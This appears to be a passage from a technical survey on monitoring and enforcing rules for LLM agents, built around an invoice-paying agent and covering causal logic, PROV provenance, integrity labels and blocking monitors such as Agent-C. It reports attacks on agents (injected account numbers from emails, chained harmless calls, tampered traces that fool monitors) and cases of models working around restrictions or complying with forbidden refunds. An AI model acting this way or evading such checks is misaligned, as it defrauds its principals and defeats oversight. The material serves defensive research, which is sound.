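1. At 14:32:05 the approver approves invoice 118 and sends a message to the payer.
2. At 14:32:07 the payer sends the money.
3. At 14:32:09 the message arrives.

The approval comes before the payment in the log, so the approval rule is satisfied. But the payer had not received the approval when it paid, and would presumably have paid without one, so the rule was satisfied only by luck.

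### Causal Past Logic

A rule can require that the acting agent had received the approval. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, provides a language for such rules. It extends earlier work by Koushik Sen and colleagues on decentralised monitoring. At each decision, a rule can refer only to events from which a chain of steps and messages leads to that decision. For an event e and an agent A, the logic defines

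last_A(e) = the latest event f of agent A such that f comes before e or is e itself

The formula @A(φ) is true at e if φ is true at last_A(e). If no event of A is visible yet, it is false. Similarly, @A.x is the value of the variable x at that event. The payer's rule could be:

@Approver.invoice = invoice

AND @Approver((status ≠ withdrawn AND status ≠ pending) SINCE status = approved)

The upper line requires that the approver's latest visible event concern the invoice the payer is about to pay. The lower line requires that the approver has given an approval and, as far as the payer can tell, has not withdrawn it since. The status "pending" marks the start of work on a new invoice, so an approval for an earlier invoice doesn't count. This works if the approver handles one invoice at a time. If it handles several at once, the company has to store a separate status for each invoice or use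 several approvers.

The payer doesn't need access to the approver's log to evaluate the rule. Each agent keeps a vector clock, a list of how many events of every agent are visible to it. It also stores the values of the rule's parts at each agent's latest visible event. Every message carries a copy of this information. The recipient compares the two clocks and replaces its stored values wherever the message is more recent. If messages arrive out of order, an older one can't overwrite newer values. In the invoice case, the clocks develop as follows:

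| Time | Event | Clock of the acting agent (approver's events, payer's events) | Rule at the payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:32:05 | Approver approves | (1, 0) | not evaluated |
| 14:32:05 | Approver sends the message | (2, 0) | not evaluated |
| 14:32:07 | Payer considers paying | (0, 1) | false |
| 14:32:09 | Payer receives the message | (2, 2) | true |
| 14:32:10 | Payer considers paying again | (2, 3) | true |

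If the payer's program had checked the rule before acting, it would have waited three seconds. Bollig's framework, ZipperGen, checks rules in this way to choose the next step of a workflow.

Bollig's own example shows that a causal rule of this kind can also be more permissive than a monitor that reads a log sorted by sending time. An agent that merges code changes has received a message that the tests passed. A later test has failed, but the agent has not yet received that message. The monitor would block the merge, while the causal rule permits it. The decision is reasonable given what the agent had received, but the faulty code still gets merged. The rule would likewise permit a payment made after the approver withdrew an approval but before the message reached the payer. A company that cares about the outcome as well as the decision should also check the complete log afterwards.

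Bollig proves that the value each agent computes locally at an event is always the correct value of the rule at that event. The proof assistant Lean has checked the central argument, but not the step from the mathematical description to finite tables and executable code. The theorem assumes that every message carries the monitor's data. If the approver tells the payer by ordinary email, without this data, the rule stays false and blocks a legitimate payment. Because the payer's monitor copies values from incoming messages, a compromised approver could presumably send it a false "approved".

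The merge rule has little overhead. It took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. With 32 agents and a rule with 16 conditions, the added data grew to 17 kilobytes per message.

Writing these rules correctly takes some care. Bollig had a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra write two workflows from short descriptions, three times each. All six final versions gave the expected results in tests. In one run, the agent first put SINCE outside the @ operator, which applies SINCE to the wrong agent's history, but it found and corrected the mistake by testing its own code.

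### One central monitor or several local ones

In Bollig's decentralised monitor, each agent evaluates its own rules. The alternative is a central monitor that receives every service's events. Dorosty, Faghih and Khamespanah (2019), in *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock*, note that a central monitor is simple, but it needs many messages, and if it fails, monitoring stops. Decentralised monitors are harder to build but avoid both problems.

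Dorosty and colleagues give an example with three drones, in which the leader must reach the destination and stay until both followers arrive. Each drone can check only its own position, so each runs a copy of the same monitor and exchanges messages with the others. The researchers prove that the monitors report a violation or satisfaction if and only if one has occurred, though possibly after a delay. The proof assumes a shared clock and a network that never loses a message.

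This method and Bollig's are both decentralised, but this one uses a shared clock to put all events into one sequence. The drones' monitors therefore determine what happened in the system as a whole. Causal Past Logic needs no clock and determines what the acting agent could have known.

For a company with a few agents, a central monitor can easily handle the events, and an auditor needs only one record. The central monitor's main weakness is that it receives events late. A local monitor can check a payment before it is made but may lack recent information. The company could use a local rule to decide whether to pay and a central monitor to check the combined log each night. If the central monitor finds a payment that the local rule wrongly allowed, the messages between the agents are probably too slow or incomplete.

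### How tracing and monitoring complement each other

Tracing gives a monitor events from many services, already linked and timed, often through software that a company has installed for other reasons. However, the link from parent span E to span F shows only that the agent's call triggered the transfer, not where the agent got the account number. Provenance models address that question.

A monitor makes traces more useful by checking them against a rule that defines what counts as wrong. Without a rule, an engineer has to search the traces for anything suspicious. A monitor can identify the exact span that broke the rule. If it reads the traces before sampling, the company can keep every trace with a violation and sample only the rest. Writing the rule also shows engineers which tools to instrument first.

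Google used Dapper for simple checks of this kind. Its engineers examined traces to see whether applications used the required authentication and encryption, and whether applications with sensitive data did not communicate with unauthorised systems. Sigelman and colleagues thought this gave better assurance than auditing the source code.

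## Provenance models and rules about where data came from

The invoice run can leave the same trace whether the agent took the account number from the list of past payments or copied it from the supplier's email. The list is the company's own record, but an agent that copies account numbers from emails could send a later payment to a fraudster. A provenance record should show which source the agent used.

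### The PROV model

The usual vocabulary for such records comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes standards for the web. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, describe provenance in terms of three types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as an email, a list of payments or an account number.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. A tool call is an activity.
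- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity.

In PROV, an agent can be a person, an organisation or running software. The manager who approves invoice 118, the company and the invoice agent are all PROV agents, but only the invoice agent runs on a language model.

| Relation | Meaning | Example from the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| used(a, e) | Activity a began to use entity e | The model call used the invoice email |
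| wasGeneratedBy(e, a) | Activity a finished producing e | The history lookup produced the list of past payments |
| wasDerivedFrom(e₂, e₁) | e₂ is a transformed or updated version of e₁, or somebody built it from e₁ | The account number came from the list |
| wasInformedBy(a₂, a₁) | Activity a₂ used something that a₁ produced | The payment call used the output of the model call |
| wasAttributedTo(e, g) | PROV agent g bears some responsibility for e | The invoice agent wrote the payment request |

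Another relation, actedOnBehalfOf, can record that the invoice agent works for the company, which keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

An activity can use one thing and generate another without the second deriving from the first. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting activity used that paint and produced the picture, but the picture does not derive from the paint. PROV does not specify how to establish that a derivation exists, which is the hard part for language models.

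### What the constraints standard checks

A companion standard already defines some checks on provenance records. Cheney, Missier and colleagues (2013), in *Constraints of the PROV Data Model*, call a record valid if it describes a consistent history. A program that checks validity looks for four kinds of error:

- Conflicting descriptions of the same thing, such as two different start times for one activity.
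- Impossible orders, such as an activity that uses an entity before anything has produced it.
- Wrong types, such as a wasInformedBy link between two emails.
- Forbidden patterns, such as one identifier that names both an entity and an activity.

The program can check the order by drawing an arrow from each event to every event that must come later and then looking for loops. For example, a record is invalid if it states that the account number derives from the payment list and that the list derives from the account number. A derived entity must be strictly newer than its source, so each would have to be newer than the other.

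This check doesn't use clock times because clocks on different machines may differ. A record can therefore be valid even if a payment at 14:32 used a list from 15:00, though the standard allows software to flag the discrepancy.

Cheney and colleagues also warn against chaining some relations. Suppose the agent's run used an email from a supplier, and a manager's review used a request that run produced. This doesn't show that the review depended on the email, because the agent may have sent the request before the email arrived. For this reason wasInformedBy is not transitive, and the standard has no rule that makes wasDerivedFrom transitive either.

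A PROV validator is in effect a monitor with a fixed set of rules for any kind of provenance. It can't detect a false record that is consistent. If an agent copied an account number from an email but the record names a payment list as the source, the record passes every check.

### PROV-AGENT and the 3D printer

PROV has no specific types for prompts or calls to a language model. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them, drawing on the Model Context Protocol. Its AIAgent class is a kind of PROV agent. Tool executions and model calls are activities, while prompts, responses and the data that an agent works on are entities. Each model call uses a prompt and a model, and generates a response attributed to the agent. The record includes the model's name, provider and settings. If a tool relied on a model call, a wasInformedBy link connects the two. The classes also cover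 ordinary computing tasks, the machines that ran them and measurements such as processor use, so a single graph can connect all of these to an agent's decision.

Developers can create these records automatically by adding one line above each tool's code and wrapping the model in a small piece of software, which then captures the inputs and outputs of every call.

Souza and colleagues demonstrated the model on a workflow for printing metal parts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of a part, sensors collect data, a physics model predicts the results of several possible control settings, and an analysis program scores them. An agent using GPT-4o then chooses a setting, and its choice becomes an input to the decision about the next layer. The researchers describe five queries on the resulting graph, including one that retrieves the prompt and response behind a surprising decision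 and one that traces a faulty decision back to its inputs and forward to the layers it may have affected.

The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the queries ran on a workflow that imitated the printing process. The demonstration shows that such a graph can answer these questions. It did not measure how many links were missing or wrong, or how much the recording slowed the work. It also did not test whether engineers found the causes of errors faster.

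The printing example also shows how quickly lineage grows. Each decision used the one before it, so the lineage of the decision for layer 1,000 contains all 999 earlier decisions. If the choice at layer 12 was a mistake, the graph shows which later layers it could have affected, but not which ones it actually affected.

### The payment as a graph

The relevant part of the invoice run looks like this, with arrows in the order of time (PROV's own arrows point from a result back to its origin):

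```
read inbox -----> invoice email --+
                                  +--> model call --> account number --> send money
find payments --> past payments --+
```

The program that runs the agent can record every link in this drawing because it passes the data along each of them. The company's rule concerns a link that is missing from the drawing. For every payment s that used an account number n, some list of past payments must be the source of n:

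used(s, n) → ∃h (past_payments(h) ∧ wasDerivedFrom(n, h))

The order of events doesn't show whether a run satisfies this rule, because the email and the list both come before the payment, whichever one the agent copied from. Parent links between spans don't show it either, because the lookup and the payment are children of the agent's span in both cases.

The known-payee rule from the earlier experiments, which flagged 70% of successful banking attacks, avoids the problem by checking whether the account number appears in the payment history. For account numbers, this is nearly as good as knowing the origin, because the money goes to an account the company has paid before, wherever the agent found the number. But comparison works only while the value stays recognisable. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent may paraphrase, summarise or combine its sources, or store them in memory, before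 they affect an action. If the agent pays a supplier because of a summary of twelve emails, the payment may not contain any text from them.

Summaries also make the rule itself harder to state. If the agent summarises the payment list and takes the number from the summary, the derivation has two steps, and other chains could be longer. A rule that follows chains of any length needs a recursive formula of the kind VeriMon supports. Even then, if the summary combines the list with the email, the number could derive from the summary without deriving from the list.

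A payment can also satisfy the rule and still be wrong. If the payment history contains account numbers for both Alder Print and Alder Paper, the agent may pick the wrong one, which still comes from that history.

### One output, ten possible sources

Suppose a model call reads ten items: the company's instructions, the list of past payments and eight emails. It writes one account number. The log shows all ten inputs and the output, but nothing in between.

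Let D be the set of items that really shaped the number and R the set of sources in the record. A cautious program records everything that the call read, which guarantees D ⊆ R. Whether this is safe depends on how the company words its rule:

| Rule | If the record has too many sources | If the record has too few sources |
|---|---|---|
| The number must not come from an email | False alarms | Missed violations |
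| The number must come from the payment history | Missed violations | False alarms |

The rule in the previous part is of the second kind, so the cautious record makes it ineffective. The payment list is always among the ten recorded sources, so the monitor never reports a violation. To be safe, the company would have to require that the number come only from the payment history, meaning that R contains nothing else.

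That version flags far too much, because once an email enters the agent's context, it is an input to every later model call. In the eight-event run, the email arrives at event 2, so the monitor would flag the proper payment at event 7. It would also flag proper payments in every other run that starts with an invoice.

Recording fewer sources requires guessing which items mattered. The agent can name its own sources, but it may cite a passage that it did not use. A second model can judge which sources were likely used, but it can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues argue that even a log of every token would not show what an output depended on. They recommend logging individual steps and using the rest of the budget for human annotation and for replaying runs with an input changed, a method covered in a later section.

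A company can also change the agent so that less guessing is needed. If a separate model call reads only the supplier's name and the payment list, the cautious record for the account number has two sources instead of ten. The name still comes from the email, so the email can still affect which supplier gets paid. But the email can no longer supply its own account number, as long as ordinary code checks that the name field contains only the name of one of the company's suppliers.

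### Influence and support

Wang and colleagues separate two questions that the word "source" tends to blur. One is whether an item influenced the agent's action. The other is whether the item supports the action, meaning that its content gives a good reason for it. All four combinations can occur:

| | Supports paying account 4471 | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| Influenced the payment | The list of past payments, if the agent took the number from it | A false note in the agent's memory that invoice 118 is overdue |
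| Didn't influence it | The same list, if the agent copied the number from the email instead | A newsletter in the inbox |

The two questions need different evidence. An accountant can check whether the payment list supports the payment by reading and comparing both, without knowing how the agent works. But this comparison can't show whether the list influenced the agent, because that depends on whether the agent would have paid the same account if the list had been missing.

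The company probably wants every payment to have support and no email to influence the choice of account. A check for support would accept the case in the lower left of the table, where the agent copied a number from the email and the number happened to be right, but a check for influence would catch it. Conversely, a check for influence could accept payment of an invoice for goods that never arrived, because every item that influenced the payment could be a genuine company record.

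Wang and colleagues identify three gaps in the works they surveyed. Few systems combine detailed provenance with more than one use, such as blocking actions, finding faults and supporting audits. None of the 25 entries in the survey's benchmark catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence and tool results through memory to the final action and any repair. Tamper-evident traces are also scarce, as mentioned earlier. The researchers collected these works by following citations from 15 starting points and rated them without a second, independent team, so the gaps describe that collection better than the whole field.

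The benchmark is missing partly because one run often allows several defensible provenance graphs. Two careful annotators could disagree about whether an email that the agent read but didn't need counts as a source, and a score against either annotator's graph would partly measure that disagreement. One suggestion in the survey is to score each link separately and give less weight to links that only some annotators drew. Until researchers agree on a scoring method like this, a claim that a provenance system is "95% accurate" will be hard to interpret.

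### Labels instead of graphs

Information-flow control, which security researchers developed in the 1970s, replaces the graph with a short label on every value. An integrity label records whether an outsider could have shaped the value. A confidentiality label records who may see it. When an activity combines several inputs, its output gets the most cautious label of each kind:

integrity(output) = lowest integrity among the inputs

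confidentiality(output) = highest confidentiality among the inputs

Before a tool runs, the system checks the labels of its arguments against a policy. The policy might allow payments only to account numbers labeled high-integrity, and might block emails that would send confidential data outside the company.

A label summarizes a value's provenance by keeping only the worst fact about its origins, so a check doesn't have to follow the chain of derivations. An auditor who wants to know which email made the value untrustworthy still needs the full provenance graph.

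When a model call reads several sources, its output gets the lowest integrity label and the highest confidentiality label among them. Suppose a call reads a supplier's email, which has low integrity, and the payment history, which is confidential. The agent can't use the output to pay anyone, because its integrity is low, or send it to the supplier as a reply, because it's confidential.

Two systems apply this approach to agents while they run, and both check individual arguments as well as the choice of tool. Fides attaches confidentiality and integrity labels and enforces them during execution. CaMeL separates control flow (the sequence of steps the agent takes) from data flow (the values that pass through those steps) and restricts how outside data can affect the agent's behaviour. For the invoice agent, this could mean fixing the steps "read the invoice, look up the account, ask for approval,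 pay" before the agent opens any email. An email could then fill in the invoice number but could not add a step. This design eases the problem of the ten sources because fewer outputs depend on everything the agent has read. It suits routine invoices better than tasks where the agent must read an email to learn what to do next.

Other systems in the survey try to follow influence more closely. NeuroTaint searches finished runs for untrusted content that affected an action after the agent had summarised it, drawn inferences from it or stored it in memory. Agent-Sentry tracks the origin of values in sensitive arguments.

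If the agent saves the note "Alder Print: account 4471" to memory, it has to save the label with it. Otherwise, next month's run may treat a sentence from an email as the company's own information. Wang and colleagues recommend that memory systems store each item's source, time of writing and later corrections, and found that current systems often provide little of this.

Labels record which sources influenced a value, but they don't show whether evidence supports a claim. For example, a high-integrity label on an account number doesn't show that the company owes Alder Print money. The survey found that these enforcement systems often lack links between claims and their evidence, so a company would need a separate check, such as matching each invoice with an order.

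### Accepting a value only from the agent's own lookup

Rules about provenance are only as reliable as the record they use. Kekatos and colleagues found that untrusted text in a trace can mislead checks that rely on the run's history. Their remedy is to accept a value only if it comes from the reply to a lookup that the agent itself issued. For a payee p, the condition is

known(p) ↔ ONCE (lookup(t) ∧ NEXT result(t, p))

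Here t ties the reply to the lookup, and NEXT is the operator written X in the section on LTL. In PROV terms, the monitor checks which activity generated the list that contains p. The program that runs the agent can record this link directly, so checking the condition doesn't require guessing what happened inside the model. The condition ensures that the monitor compares the number in the payment with a genuine list, but it doesn't establish where the model found that number.

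In the tests by Kekatos and colleagues, the stricter condition removed the weakness completely, and the rules flagged exactly as many successful attacks and benign runs as before. The two versions of the rule give the same results on traces that nobody has tampered with, so an evaluation without tampering would not show that the stricter version is safer.

The researchers claim this only for the attacks they tested. The condition doesn't protect against an attacker who can forge a matching lookup or control the tool that answers it. The company also has to decide which tools count as lookups, because reading the inbox is also a call the agent makes, but it returns whatever suppliers wrote.

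NEXT could cause trouble when an agent issues two lookups at once, because at least one reply won't come directly after its call. A rule that matches replies to calls by an identifier, wherever they occur, would avoid this.

Kekatos and colleagues propose three further requirements. A trusted contact must have existed before the session began, an approval must name the exact payee and amount, and a new payee needs explicit confirmation. They could not test these because the recorded runs lack the necessary fields.

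### Records that reveal later changes

Binding values to lookups protects the trace from text that the agent reads, but not from the people who store it. A company's own engineers have little reason to falsify a trace they are using to find a fault. An outside auditor can't assume the company has so little reason, because it may be the one under investigation.

A common protection is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any data into a short code, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same code. Each entry's code also covers the code before it:

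cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, eventᵢ)

For the invoice run, this produces eight codes. If someone changes event 6 from "refused" to "approved", c₆, c₇ and c₈ all change. Deleting or reordering events also changes the final code. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all eight codes, so the company has to send c₈ to the auditor when the run ends. To protect a run that is still in progress, it would have to send each code as soon as it is computed.

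PROV records need an extra step because the statements in a PROV document have no fixed order. Two files can contain the same statements in a different order or format, and the codes computed from them will differ even though nobody has changed the content. Moreau's *A Canonical Form for PROV Documents* defines a single standard form for every PROV document, valid or not. A signature on that form lets a reader confirm who wrote the record and that nobody has altered it. PROV also allows a set of provenance statements to be an entity with its own provenance, so the payment service's and the invoice agent's accounts of the same transfer can stay separate.

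None of this makes a record true or complete. If the agent's software never recorded a payment, or recorded the wrong source for an account number, the chain preserves the error. Wang and colleagues make the same point about signed traces that contain a mistaken claim of support.

Keeping complete traces can conflict with privacy, because traces contain bank details, private emails and sometimes passwords, which the company may have to delete or withhold. One option is to protect only the structure of the graph, meaning which items existed, how they were linked and in what order. An auditor could then detect deleted or reordered entries without seeing any account numbers. But if the company has deleted the text of the invoice email, the auditor can no longer check whether the account number in the payment was also in the email.

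## Blocking an action before it is executed

A tamper-evident record can prove that the invoice agent paid a fraudster, but it can't reverse the payment. Preventing the payment requires enforcement, in which a monitor gives its verdict at event 7 of the run, the call to the payment tool, before the program around the model executes that call. Detection can use the same rule and even the same monitor, but its verdict may come too late to prevent the action. For instance, a monitor that reads finished spans can't detect the payment until the transfer is complete.

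Let u be the trace so far and a the action that the agent proposes. A monitor that enforces a property P lets a through on one condition:

at least one continuation of ua satisfies P

In the terms of three-valued monitoring, it blocks a whenever the verdict on ua would be "false".

*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) describes a third technique, adaptation, which lets a violation happen and then limits the damage. For example, a monitor could switch off the payment tool after the first unapproved payment, which prevents a second but doesn't undo the first.

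### The cost of late detection

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes unintended actions that Anthropic's model Claude took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

Suppose an agent with web access submits a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website, and its developer notices only two months later. Detectives could have spent those two months following a false lead, and no later verdict could recover that time. Only a check before the agent submitted the form could have prevented this.

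After such an incident, the developer could cut off the agent's web access. This would be the least selective form of enforcement, since it would block every action on a real website, harmful or not.

### What a monitor can achieve by stopping a run

The simplest enforcing monitor can only end the run. Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, where enforcing a property means stopping every run that violates it and never stopping a run that satisfies it. Xiao and colleagues build their checks of agents' tool calls on this result.

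1. If a run violates P, the monitor stops it after some finite beginning u.
2. The monitor has seen only u, so it also stops every other run that begins with u.
3. None of those runs can satisfy P, because the monitor would then have stopped an acceptable run.
4. So u is a bad prefix, and every violation of P has one.

The converse fails. "A manager answers every request within an hour" is a safety property, but stopping the agent doesn't make the manager answer.

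The monitor cannot enforce the rule that every valid invoice is eventually paid at all. No finite trace violates this rule, so there is never a violation that would justify stopping the agent. Stopping it would make matters worse by preventing it from paying.

Ending a run can also cause damage. Suppose the agent has converted 1,840 euros into pounds to pay a British supplier, and the monitor then blocks the payment and ends the run. The company now holds pounds it doesn't need. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping partway through a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. They argue that whether to block, warn, reverse earlier steps or call a person depends on the use.

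### Suppressing and inserting actions

Other monitors can change a run without ending it. Cassar describes two ways to do this, which go back to machines called edit automata. The monitor can suppress an action, so that the unapproved payment is not made and the run continues. It can also insert an action, for example by requesting the missing approval and letting the payment through once it is granted.

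Together, these powers let a monitor enforce more rules. Suppose every payment must eventually be followed by a ledger entry. A monitor that can only stop the run cannot enforce this rule, because a missing entry could always still come later. But a monitor that can hold actions back could queue the payment until the agent submits the entry, then execute both. If the agent never submits the entry, the payment is not made. This works only if the agent can write the entry without seeing the payment's confirmation.

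The same method doesn't help with unpaid invoices, because the monitor can't hold back a supplier's email until the agent has paid. The monitor would have to make the payment itself, which requires an account number, an amount, an approval and a deadline. It would then need the same checks as the agent.

Cassar names two standards for an enforcing monitor. It is sound if the resulting run always satisfies the rule, and transparent if it doesn't change runs that already satisfy the rule. A monitor that blocks every payment is sound for the approval rule but not transparent. A transparent monitor can still have a high benign firing rate, because it will block harmless payments if the rule forbids them.

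### AgentSpec and Agent-C

*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language in which each rule has three parts: a triggering event, conditions, and a response. For the invoice agent, the event could be a call to the payment tool, the condition an amount above 1,000 euros, and the response a request for the user's confirmation. Another possible response is to have the agent re-examine what it has done. The paper applies the language to agents that run code, act in physical environments or drive cars.

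*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks each call while the model is producing it. Agent-C translates the rules, the trace and the proposed call into one logical formula. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then looks for a continuation that satisfies the rules. If it finds none, Agent-C rejects the call. With an open model, Agent-C then makes the rejected choice less likely and generates the call again from the start. Commercial providers don't give outsiders that much control, so with their models Agent-C discards the call and prompts the model again. If it runs out of attempts, it inserts a harmless call containing an error message, which the model receives at its next step.

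Agent-C can also check the current state of a tool. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, even though its instructions forbade this. Agent-C compared the requested account with the order record and blocked the refund.

Kamath and colleagues tested several methods on tau-bench's retail and airline tasks. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B, an open model. DynaGuard is a language model that judges each call against the written policy.

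| Method | Retail: runs within policy | Retail: tasks completed within policy | Airline: runs within policy | Airline: tasks completed within policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

The 100% is what the system's soundness theorem predicts, so it mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The researchers also wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and AgentSpec's developers might have written better ones. The completion figures are more interesting because blocking could easily have prevented the agent from finishing its work. Instead, the agent completed about twice as many tasks within policy with Agent-C as without enforcement.

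The gains were smaller for stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 76.5% to 80.5% on retail tasks and from 42.0% to 43.5% on airline tasks. The results by task give a combined gain from 66.1% to 69.3%, which matches the conference abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, but another abstract of the paper gives 71.8% to 75.2%. In 17 retail tasks where the user tried to get something forbidden, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in five without enforcement and in none with Agent-C.

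Enforcement took time. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task lasted 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without enforcement.

Agent-C can't make an agent meet its obligations either. The solver checks only that a compliant continuation is logically possible, and paying an invoice later is always possible. If the model tries to finish with an obligation still open, Agent-C ends the run with an error, which alerts the company but leaves the invoice unpaid.

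### Warnings, forced stops and training

Elkoussy and Perez used one set of rules in two ways. In "block and warn", the monitor blocks a violating call and explains why, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it unchanged. In "soft block", repeated violations of the same rule end the run. The researchers scored each run by the weight of the rules it violated:

C = 1 − (weight of violated rules / weight of all rules)

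They tested seven models on artificial tasks with generic tools, 360 runs per model and setting. The table shows the average scores.

| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
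| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings helped five of the seven models, but accuracy rose by only about two percentage points on average. The monitor would have let any agent proceed if it insisted, but few did. Ending the run gave three models their lowest score, probably because the score also counts required steps, which a stopped agent can no longer take. Rules about what must eventually happen aren't used for blocking, and the researchers check them after the run.

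The score can also serve as a reward in training. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 simplified tasks. On the full benchmark, its compliance score rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and its accuracy from 13.4% to 57.2%, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. These gains can't all be attributed to the compliance reward, because half of the total reward came from correct answers and similarity to a model solution. Training also doesn't guarantee that the agent will comply on its next run, so a trained agent would still need a monitor. If a rule is wrong, training could teach the agent to follow it anyway, a risk that the researchers did not study.

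### Intervening before the agent proposes a violation

The systems above wait for a forbidden proposal. Alamdari and colleagues try to act earlier. At each step, their monitor has the model generate several possible versions of its next three steps and counts how many break a rule:

estimated risk = continuations with a violation / continuations sampled

If four of ten continuations contain an unapproved payment, the estimated risk is 0.4. Above a chosen threshold, the monitor intervenes in one of three ways:

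- Resample: generate five outputs and use the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- Inject: add a reminder to the prompt, based on what remains of the rule after formula progression.
- Switch: take the next output from a copy of the model that has instructions to follow the rules but not to do the task.

The sampled steps receive no new input, so the estimate can't account for what the next email will contain. The section after next covers monitors that instead learn risks from past runs.

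Alamdari and colleagues tested the interventions in the package, cooking and science environments described earlier, with 40 runs per method. Violation rates fell overall without a significant loss in task performance, and every combination of model and environment benefited from at least one intervention. The last finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if all three interventions had no effect, at least one would beat the baseline by chance about three times out of four. To find out whether an intervention works, a company would have to choose it in advance and test it on new runs.

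### Why firing rates on recorded runs don't predict the effect of blocking

When Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs, their rules flagged 29.3% of benign ones. Live blocking may ruin a different share of ordinary tasks, because the recorded agents never learned that their actions had been flagged. An agent blocked during a live run reads the refusal and may ask for approval and finish the job, try another tool, repeat the call or give up.

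Let f be the share of benign runs that a rule flags and r the share of those that the agent still completes after a refusal. If the agent would have completed every task without blocking, the share it completes with blocking is

(1 − f) + f × r

With f = 0.293, this ranges from 70.7% to 100% depending on r, which a replay can't measure. In AgentDojo, r would probably be low because nobody is there to approve anything, but it could be close to 1 with a manager who answers quickly. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but live blocking would prevent fewer if agents found another way to carry out the attacker's instruction.

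Xiao and colleagues prove that, for safety properties, checking a run live gives the same result as checking its complete trace afterwards. The theorem concerns one given trace, and blocking an action produces a different trace, so the result doesn't extend to blocking.

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured what happens after a refusal. They tested two small open models in 2,970 runs on tau-bench. In two of the three set-ups, a second copy of the model checked each proposed action and could reject it up to three times. After the third rejection, the program executed the last proposal anyway. The checker intercepted up to 94.1% of forbidden proposals, yet the agents never completed more than 5.3% of tasks without a violation. Checking also multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8.

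Sah and colleagues conclude that agents can't recover from a refusal. Their figures give at least as much support to another explanation, that the checker missed violations. Among the checked runs, those with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither, so a refusal made little difference to models that failed most tasks anyway. In the retail tasks, one of the models made up customer or order identifiers in 93.7% of its runs. The 94.1% can't include most of these inventions, because the checker would then have rejected roughly 10,000 proposals, and the whole study recorded only about 2,400 series of rejections, nearly all with just one rejection.

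Dantas and colleagues call the result the most consequential in their survey but add that it rests on this one study. Agent-C's results on the same benchmark also suggest that agents can safely complete more tasks than this even with blocking, although the two studies used different models and defined violations differently.

### "Each action was checked, so the run is safe"

This inference is tempting, and part of it is sound. An empty trace complies with a safety rule. If the monitor lets an action through only when the trace still complies afterwards, then the trace complies after every action. Kamath and colleagues prove essentially this for Agent-C. But the proof establishes that the run follows the rule, and getting from there to "safe" takes four premises:

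1. The rule forbids every action that would be harmful by itself.
2. The labels describe the actions correctly.
3. Every action goes through the check, and the program executes none that fails it.
4. No harm comes from a combination of actions that the rule permits.

The first premise can fail even in a carefully written rule. Tau-bench's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues call their formula a faithful translation, but it accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its identifier. A refund to a stranger's gift card would therefore pass unless the refund tool itself checks who owns the card.

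In a run without a checker from Sah and colleagues' study, a customer asked to change a delivery address but didn't want to share personal information. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted this as identification. A labeller that marks "identity verified" after any successful lookup would have incorrectly recorded that the agent followed the procedure.

The third premise is false by design in two of the systems above. Sah and colleagues' program executes an action after three rejections, which happened in 28 runs, and "block and warn" allows a call when the agent repeats it. These choices make sense in an experiment but not for real payments. Timing can also defeat a check. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the tools' state, but a manager might withdraw an approval between the check and the transfer. If an agent proposes two payments at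 once and the monitor checks both against the same trace, each may be within the spending limit even if their total exceeds it. The payment service can prevent both problems by handling payments one at a time and repeating the check just before each transfer.

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. Kekatos and colleagues report that STAC's attacks, which chain together harmless-looking calls, succeed more than 90% of the time. The invoice agent might have permission to correct a supplier's account number and to pay known suppliers. If it "corrects" Alder Print's number to a fraudster's and then pays the next invoice, both actions pass when checked separately. A temporal rule can forbid this, but only if somebody has anticipated the sequence. AgentDojo's 68 tools allow 4,624 ordered pairs of calls and more than 314,000 sequences of three.

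A company can avoid listing harmful combinations by permitting only a few fixed sequences of steps, like the one described for CaMeL in the previous section. It then has to review only those sequences. But the monitor also blocks harmless steps that nobody listed, such as asking a supplier about a missing invoice number.

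## Requirements on probabilities, which no single run can settle
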